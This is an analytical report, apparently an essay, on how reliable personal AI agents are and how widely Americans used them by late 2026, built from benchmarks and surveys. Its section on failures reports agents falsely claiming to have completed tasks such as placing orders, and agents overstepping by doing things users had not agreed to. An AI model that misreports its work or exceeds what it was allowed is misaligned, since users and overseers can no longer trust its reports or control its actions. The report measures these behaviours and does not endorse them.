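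This example assumes a 98% success rate on a single step, whereas the 98% for office work is a score on whole tasks. Single steps are measured less often. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on individual parts of web pages, and in its repeated runs the best of four small models passed 95%, a little below the 98% assumed here.

Agents can do much better if they check their work. Suppose an agent looks at the page after each step, notices half of its mistakes, and retries those steps once, with the same 98% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.98, or about 99%.

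| Share of mistakes the agent notices | Chance of finishing 20 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Half | 81% |
| Four in five | 92% |
| All | 99% |

Noticing mistakes therefore matters as much as avoiding them. An agent that notices four in five of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.6% of its steps right but never checks them. But an agent can notice only mistakes that leave a visible sign, such as the error message when a booking reference is rejected. A misread price looks like any other price. Some steps also can't be repeated, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket.

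The agent could also start the whole errand again. On the same assumptions, a second attempt would raise its chance of success from 67% to 89%. But real failures are less random than that. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 64% of its runs in the September test. If every errand had been equally likely to fail, it would have completed about 26% of them in all three runs, but it completed 57%. On the remaining errands, it succeeded in only about one run in six. Starting again wouldn't have helped much with those, because the agent tended to fail at the same errands each time.

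This is partly good news for users, who can learn which errands are safe to hand over. Learning this takes a while, though, because one success is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. OpenClaw succeeded in 42% of its runs but completed only 22% of the errands every time it tried them. In a different evaluation, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that of the 24 tasks passed at least once in five runs, only 12 were passed in all five.

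### What METR's 27 hours means

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report finding in November that public models can do up to 27 hours of work on METR's newer, harder tasks. This sounds far more impressive than any of the figures above, and would suggest that the models can also handle everyday tasks such as checking in for a flight.

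The figure is a 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours. Nor does it mean that the model is reliable on tasks of that length, since it is predicted to fail half the time.

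A success rate of one half is often good enough in programming, where a failed attempt usually does little harm, but it would be useless for booking a flight. METR's tasks are also largely software work, and those behind the 27-hour figure have answers that are easy to check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task. Comparing a few bags might take a person only half an hour, yet the best agents passed fewer than half of the comparison tasks in November.

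METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its office, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Research work is very different from everyday errands, but both results suggest that skill at checkable tasks only partly carries over to tasks that depend on judgement.

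This result partly supports Steinberger's premise that skill at code "just maps into other domains". Agents got better at everyday tasks as the models got better at programming, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 49% is more than double GPT-5.5's. But they were still far less reliable at these tasks than expected from their progress in code.

### Failing, finishing wrongly and claiming success

An agent asked to check a traveller in for a flight may report that it couldn't, which only wastes time, and the traveller then checks in by hand. Other failures do more harm. The agent may check them in but pay for a seat they didn't want. Or it may report that they are checked in when they are not, so they have no reason to suspect a problem until they reach the airport.

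A simple success rate counts all three as the same failure. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard separates the first two for a newer set of 130 tasks. Its only entry, from May, is for a model called Owl Alpha running in OpenClaw. The agent got 18% of the tasks right. It never reached a valid final submission in 52%, and in the other 30% it submitted something the judge didn't accept as what the user had asked for. Most of its submissions were therefore wrong. Owl Alpha was not a leading model, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

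By November, four of the best agents on EverydayBench produced a valid file in 99.7% of runs but passed only 51% of the tasks on average. In nearly half of their runs, the user got an answer that looked complete but fell short. Huang and colleagues restarted any run that crashed or ran out of time, so outright failures would be more common in practice.

Rates of false reporting are harder to find. Olieslagers and colleagues gave agents eight tasks designed to elicit unsupported claims, such as saying they had placed an order when they hadn't. OpenClaw made a false or unsourced claim in 4 of 23 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4 of 22, and Fo in none of 20. These numbers are too small to rank the three. They probably also overstate how often agents falsely report success on ordinary errands, because the tasks were meant to provoke false claims and the counts include invented facts.

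Artificial Analysis found that models doing office work usually reported a task as done even when they had lost points on it. An agent can do this without deception, for example by misreading a number and not detecting the error. Asking an agent whether it succeeded is therefore a poor way to check its work.

### The time users spend supervising

An agent saves time only if describing the errand, answering questions and checking the result take less time than doing the errand yourself. None of these benchmarks measured that in minutes, but the September test counted how often its simulated user replied to the agent, which roughly indicates how often a real user would be interrupted.

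In tasks where the agent might overstep by doing something the user hadn't agreed to, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 25% of runs and Fo in 6%. The user replied to Opus 0.42 times per run and to Fo 0.82 times. Over 100 such runs, Fo's user would send 40 more replies, and Fo would overstep in about 19 fewer runs. The extra replies seem worthwhile when overstepping means sending an email to the wrong person.

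The tradeoff is worse on ordinary errands. In matching tasks where the user was happy for the agent to go ahead, the user still replied 0.42 times per run to Fo and 0.16 times to Opus, and those extra replies prevented nothing. Most real errands are probably like this, so a cautious agent will use up much of its user's patience on questions with obvious answers.

The time an agent saves depends on how much supervision it needs and how often it succeeds. Suppose an errand takes 15 minutes by hand. Delegating it takes 5 minutes of instructions, replies and checking, and if the agent fails, the user still has to do the whole errand.

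| Agent's success rate | User's average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 15 minutes | None |
| 42% | 14 minutes | 1 minute |
| 64% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 71% | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 98% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

The success rates are those of the agents above, but the times are invented. On these assumptions, an agent with April's best score would have saved its user no time, while the best agents of the autumn would save about five minutes per errand, which cancelling one wrong order could easily use up.

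Longer tasks are more promising. If planning a holiday takes two hours by hand and ten minutes to supervise, an agent that succeeds two times in three saves 70 minutes on average. But ten minutes may not be enough to check the agent's work. In November, the strongest agents' most common research fault was claiming more than the cited page supported, which a user can discover only by opening the page.

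## How many people used a personal agent by the end of 2026

In early December 2026, probably between 1% and 5% of American adults used a personal agent in an ordinary week, most likely 2% or 3%. These figures are based mainly on an outside firm's estimate of how many people use Muse, which has millions of users. Surveys give higher shares, but they define an agent more loosely.

### What the surveys asked

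The best evidence from before Steinberger's forecast is a poll that Ipsos ran with Epoch AI on 3–6 March. Half of its representative sample of 2,021 American adults had used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). Ipsos showed those users a list of ways to use AI and asked which they had ever tried. Only 9% chose "used an AI system that autonomously completed tasks".

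That is about 4.5% of all adults, or between 3.6% and 5.4% allowing for sampling error. The true share may be slightly higher, because Ipsos didn't ask people who hadn't used AI that week, and a few of them may have tried an agent earlier. The figure includes anybody who had tried an agent once, so the share who used one regularly must have been lower.

*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 8% of 7,675 American adults surveyed in June said they currently used "agentic AI". The figure comes from Channel V Media, a New York public relations agency, which didn't disclose how the survey defined an agent and gave the share as 7% in its own email promoting the results. The agency also sells companies help with how AI describes them, so it benefits if agents look popular.

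Differences in wording or sampling between polls could easily explain the rise from 4.5% to 8% in three months, since polls can disagree by much more than that on simpler questions. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that in mid-May, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. If that poll and Ipsos's measured the same thing, AI use stalled for a year and then jumped by 15 percentage points in ten weeks. It is much more likely that the two polls differed in wording or sampling.

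Both agent figures also predate Muse. Epoch AI and Ipsos polled 2,015 adults on 9–11 October, a month after Muse came out, in the first wave of a monthly series. However, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that wording changes since March may affect the answers. The series will therefore be more useful for following AI use in 2027 than for measuring growth since the forecast.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) survey ran from 1 to 5 April, just after Steinberger spoke in Tokyo. It lists 23 things people might have done with AI, but booking or buying something is not among them. The closest is writing an email, which 20% had done. YouGov left 58 other questions out of the published results, and some of those may have been about agents.

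### When a chatbot or a speaker counts as an agent

In February, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Of these, 29% named chatbots, 2% named virtual assistants, and fewer than 0.5% named agents. Someone who doesn't know the word has to guess what a survey means by it, so survey results depend heavily on how "agent" is defined.

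| What counts as an agent | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An AI chatbot | 49% of US adults use one | Pew Research Center |
| A smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo | 35% of US adults have one | Pew Research Center |
| AI that acted for the person in the past six months | 16% across 23 markets | EY |
| "Agentic AI", with no published definition | 8% of US adults use it | Rijo |
| An AI system that autonomously completed tasks | About 4.5% of US adults have tried one | Ipsos |
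| Muse, used in any way in a week | At most 1.5% of US adults | The Information |

A smart speaker that turns off the lights acts for its owner, so there is some case for counting it as a personal agent. But many speakers only carry out fixed commands, whereas Muse or OpenClaw works out the steps itself.

The consultancy EY got 16% from a survey of 18,152 people. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports that 10% had used an agent to buy products, 11% let AI refill their shopping carts and pay, and 11% let it manage their finances or do their banking. Another 9% had used a self-driving vehicle, which is not a personal agent. Some people may also have counted a regular grocery subscription or an automatic transfer into savings.

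The overlap between these answers is also suspicious. The four shares add up to 41%, so if the 16% are the people who claimed at least one of the four, they claimed two or three each on average. Some people do automate everything they can, but others probably say yes to every survey question.

Ipsos's wording worked better. Three-quarters of the AI users it surveyed had typed a prompt and 48% had used AI to search the web, so most of them didn't count an ordinary chatbot as a system that completes tasks autonomously.

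4.5% of adults is about 12 million people, which is a lot for March, because ChatGPT agent had peaked at four million weekly users worldwide and OpenClaw was still mostly for developers. Many of the 12 million may have used a coding agent or an automated tool at work. The June figure of 8% is harder to believe, because it would mean about 21 million current users, several times as many as the known personal agents could account for.

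Part of the gap can be explained by people who have used AI to carry out a task but don't have a personal agent. Rijo notes that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search engine, has taken restaurant reservations for Americans since November 2025. Someone who books a table this way may reasonably say in a survey that they have used AI that acts, but they don't have an assistant that can read their email and deal with whatever comes up.

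### Muse's share of American adults

Converting Muse's user numbers into shares of US adults requires an estimate of the adult population. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) equates 4.5% of adults with 12 million people, which implies about 267 million adults. The usual round figure of 270 million would give almost the same shares.

| Muse in autumn 2026 | Number | Share of 267 million adults |
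|---|---|---|
| Daily users, 16 October | 2.5 million | 0.9% |
| People who gave it a prompt in a week, about 1 October | Over 3 million | 1.1% |
| People who used it in any way in a week, about 1 October | Over 4 million | 1.5% |
| US downloads, by 21 October | 10.2 million | 3.8% |

EconoTimes reported Sensor Tower's estimates of daily use and downloads, and The Information reported Meta's weekly figures. The shares for daily and weekly use count every user as an American adult. About 94% of Muse's downloads were in the United States, so these shares are only slightly too high.

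The share based on downloads is four times the share based on daily use. The share who gave Muse a prompt in a week is the fairest of the four measures, because people can find an assistant useful without using it every day.

These figures are about two months old, and Muse was growing. Daily use rose by 15% in the week before 16 October. If it had kept rising at that rate for seven more weeks, Muse would have had about 6.6 million daily users by 4 December (2.5 million × 1.15^7). In early October, Muse had roughly twice as many weekly users as daily users. At that ratio, it would have had about 13 million weekly users by 4 December, or 5% of adults.

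That is the top of the range. Muse probably fell short of it, because its growth depended heavily on advertising and few apps keep growing by 15% a week. The bottom of the range, 1%, would mean Muse had lost some of its users since October, as ChatGPT agent did in 2025, but Muse's better retention makes this less likely.

There is no similar figure for March. ChatGPT agent had fallen below one million weekly users worldwide by late 2025, and OpenClaw had at most a few million even after its downloads peaked in the summer. Since many of those people lived outside the United States, probably fewer than 0.5% of American adults used a personal agent each week in March.

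### Why users of different agents can't be added together

Adding users of OpenClaw and OpenAI's Dots to Muse's total would count many people more than once. An enthusiast might run OpenClaw on a spare computer, try Muse because it is free, and have a Dot through a ChatGPT subscription.

Suppose three million people use Muse in a week, one million use a Dot and one million use OpenClaw. (The last two numbers are invented.) The total number of people could be from three million, if everyone who uses a Dot or OpenClaw also uses Muse, to five million, if nobody uses more than one. That is between 1.1% and 1.9% of American adults.

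The available figures measure different things. Muse's figures cover days and weeks, mostly in one country. OpenClaw's are mostly worldwide downloads, many of them automated.

OpenAI hasn't published how many people have a Dot, but the number of ChatGPT subscribers gives an upper limit. In March, 4% of American adults paid for ChatGPT themselves and another 3% had a subscription through an employer or school, according to Ipsos. If those shares have stayed about the same, at most about 7% of American adults could have had a Dot in early December. The actual limit is lower because some of them have the cheap Go plan, which doesn't include one.

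Personal agents are still rare among people who use AI. ChatGPT had nearly a billion users in early 2026, and Chinese AI apps had 537 million in August. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the two groups hardly overlap, and well over a billion people use AI of some kind. Muse's four million weekly users are less than 0.4% of them. Even if OpenClaw, Dots and the Chinese agents brought the world total to 20 million, that would be less than 2%.

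The gap between daily generative AI users and daily Muse users in the United States depends on the survey. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 30% of adults use generative AI every day, or about thirty people for each daily Muse user. That figure comes from a trade association for technology companies. In Ipsos's March poll, about 8% of adults used AI nearly every day, which would make the ratio about nine to one.

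### Who uses agents, and for what

The differences between countries are large. EY sorted its 23 markets into three groups, partly by how many people already used autonomous AI.

| Group | Some of its members | Average share using autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | China, India, Brazil, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 24% |
| Transitional | United States, Germany, Italy, Singapore | 13% |
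| Lagging | Japan, United Kingdom, France, Canada | 11% |

EY's broad definition makes these shares less reliable, but the ranking of countries is more believable than the shares themselves. The ranking is also consistent with the spring craze for OpenClaw in China. For China, India, Brazil and Japan, EY's results represent only people with internet access, which overstates use in countries where many people have none.

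EY gives 10% for Norway but doesn't publish a separate figure for Japan, where Steinberger made his forecast. Japan is in the lowest group, which suggests that his audience at ClawCon was even less typical of its country than a similar crowd in Seoul or Shanghai would have been.

Most data on age, income and occupation covers AI in general rather than agents. In the June survey, 47% of Millennials used generative AI, compared with 44% of Generation Z, 42% of Generation X and 32% of Boomers. Attitudes to agents may vary more with age, since Ipsos' *How Americans feel about AI shopping agents* found Generation Z the most eager to let an agent shop for them.

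Income matters more. USAFacts, using Census Bureau data from June 2025, reports that someone had recently used AI in 77% of households earning at least $150,000, but in only 40% of those earning under $25,000. The share was 67% for employed people and 44% for unemployed people. Until September, users of personal agents were probably richer than AI users in general, because the main agents required a subscription or payment for a model. Muse's free version removes that requirement, so its users may be more like the general public, but Meta hasn't said what they earn or do for a living.

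Employment seems to make little difference to whether people use agents. In the June survey, 7% of employees used agentic AI, about the same as the share of all adults. This is weak evidence because "agentic AI" was undefined, but it doesn't suggest that people use agents only because their employers provide them.

Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, reports that previous experience with AI and pressure predict who will be ready first to let an agent shop, pay and book for them. People who are ready to use an agent may not actually use one, but those who are short of time have the most to gain.

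Shopping is the best-documented use. By late October, more than a quarter of Muse's engaged users had shopped with it. For other tasks, surveys mostly report what people would delegate. In June, 12% of American adults said they would let an agent book a restaurant, 11% buy groceries and 10% manage a smart home. Only 6% said they would let AI teach their children, and 5% would let it buy a car.

Altogether, 40% would have delegated at least one task, but no more than 12% would have delegated any particular task. People apparently want help with different chores. This favours a general agent in one way, since one product can do them all. But a person who wants help with only one chore has little reason to connect an inbox and a bank account to get it.

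### Why other people hold back

Some people don't want any AI, let alone an agent. Pew Research Center asked the 51% of American adults who didn't use chatbots in February why they didn't, and respondents could give more than one reason.

| Major reason for not using chatbots | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% |
| Worried about how their personal information will be used | 54% |
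| Don't trust the information | 45% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% |

Two-thirds of these non-users, or about a third of all adults, thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. Hardly any of them would have given an agent access to their email in that time. People change their minds, and some may use an agent without thinking of it as AI, but Steinberger's forecast covered only nine months.

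Among everyone else, distrust depends largely on what the agent would be allowed to do. In June, the consultancy Accenture reported that 74% of consumers would trust a personal agent more than their best friend (Hale, 2026, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*). But according to Chain Store Age, only 32% would let an agent choose what to buy before they paid for it themselves, and 9% would let it complete purchases on its own. People can express trust in a survey without risking anything, so the 9% figure is the most informative.

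Other surveys also found that people want to keep control of their money. Ipsos found that most Americans want the final say over a shopping agent's transactions, and would limit it to smaller purchases or brands they had approved in advance. YouGov asked what people would let AI do without human oversight. Negotiating the price of a major purchase was among the most acceptable tasks, but only 28% would definitely or probably allow it.

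Muse and Dots already ask before they spend money, so wanting final approval is no reason to avoid either. Worries about personal data are harder to address. In February, 71% of American adults told Pew Research Center that more use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and a personal agent needs more of that information than a chatbot does.

Cost was a serious obstacle until September. Only 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves in March and 1% paid for Claude, so an agent limited to subscribers could reach few people. Meta then offered Americans a free agent, Muse, and advertised it heavily, but six weeks later fewer than 4% of adults had downloaded it. Price therefore can't be the main reason most Americans still had no agent, though some may not have heard of Muse yet.

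Outside North America, availability probably affected use the most. Muse launched in the United States, and only about 700,000 of its 10.9 million downloads came from elsewhere. Dots reached most of Europe only in December, and only for subscribers. Someone in Japan who wanted a free, simple personal agent in 2026 had far fewer options than someone in Texas, so low use in Japan is weak evidence of low demand.

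In the United States, lack of need is probably the largest obstacle, though it is hard to separate from distrust because people who distrust a product often say they aren't interested in it. But EY also asked what benefits people expected when organisations used AI, and 57% chose faster service, 57% chose lower prices and only 25% chose having fewer decisions to make. An agent that saves a few minutes and then has to be checked offers most people little of what they want.

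Distrust seems to limit what people delegate to an agent more than whether they try one. Many Muse users linked their bank accounts within weeks, despite Meta's reputation for collecting personal data. In Accenture's survey, 31% said they would be more comfortable with autonomous agents after one successful low-risk purchase, such as household staples, provided they could override the agent and get help when something went wrong.
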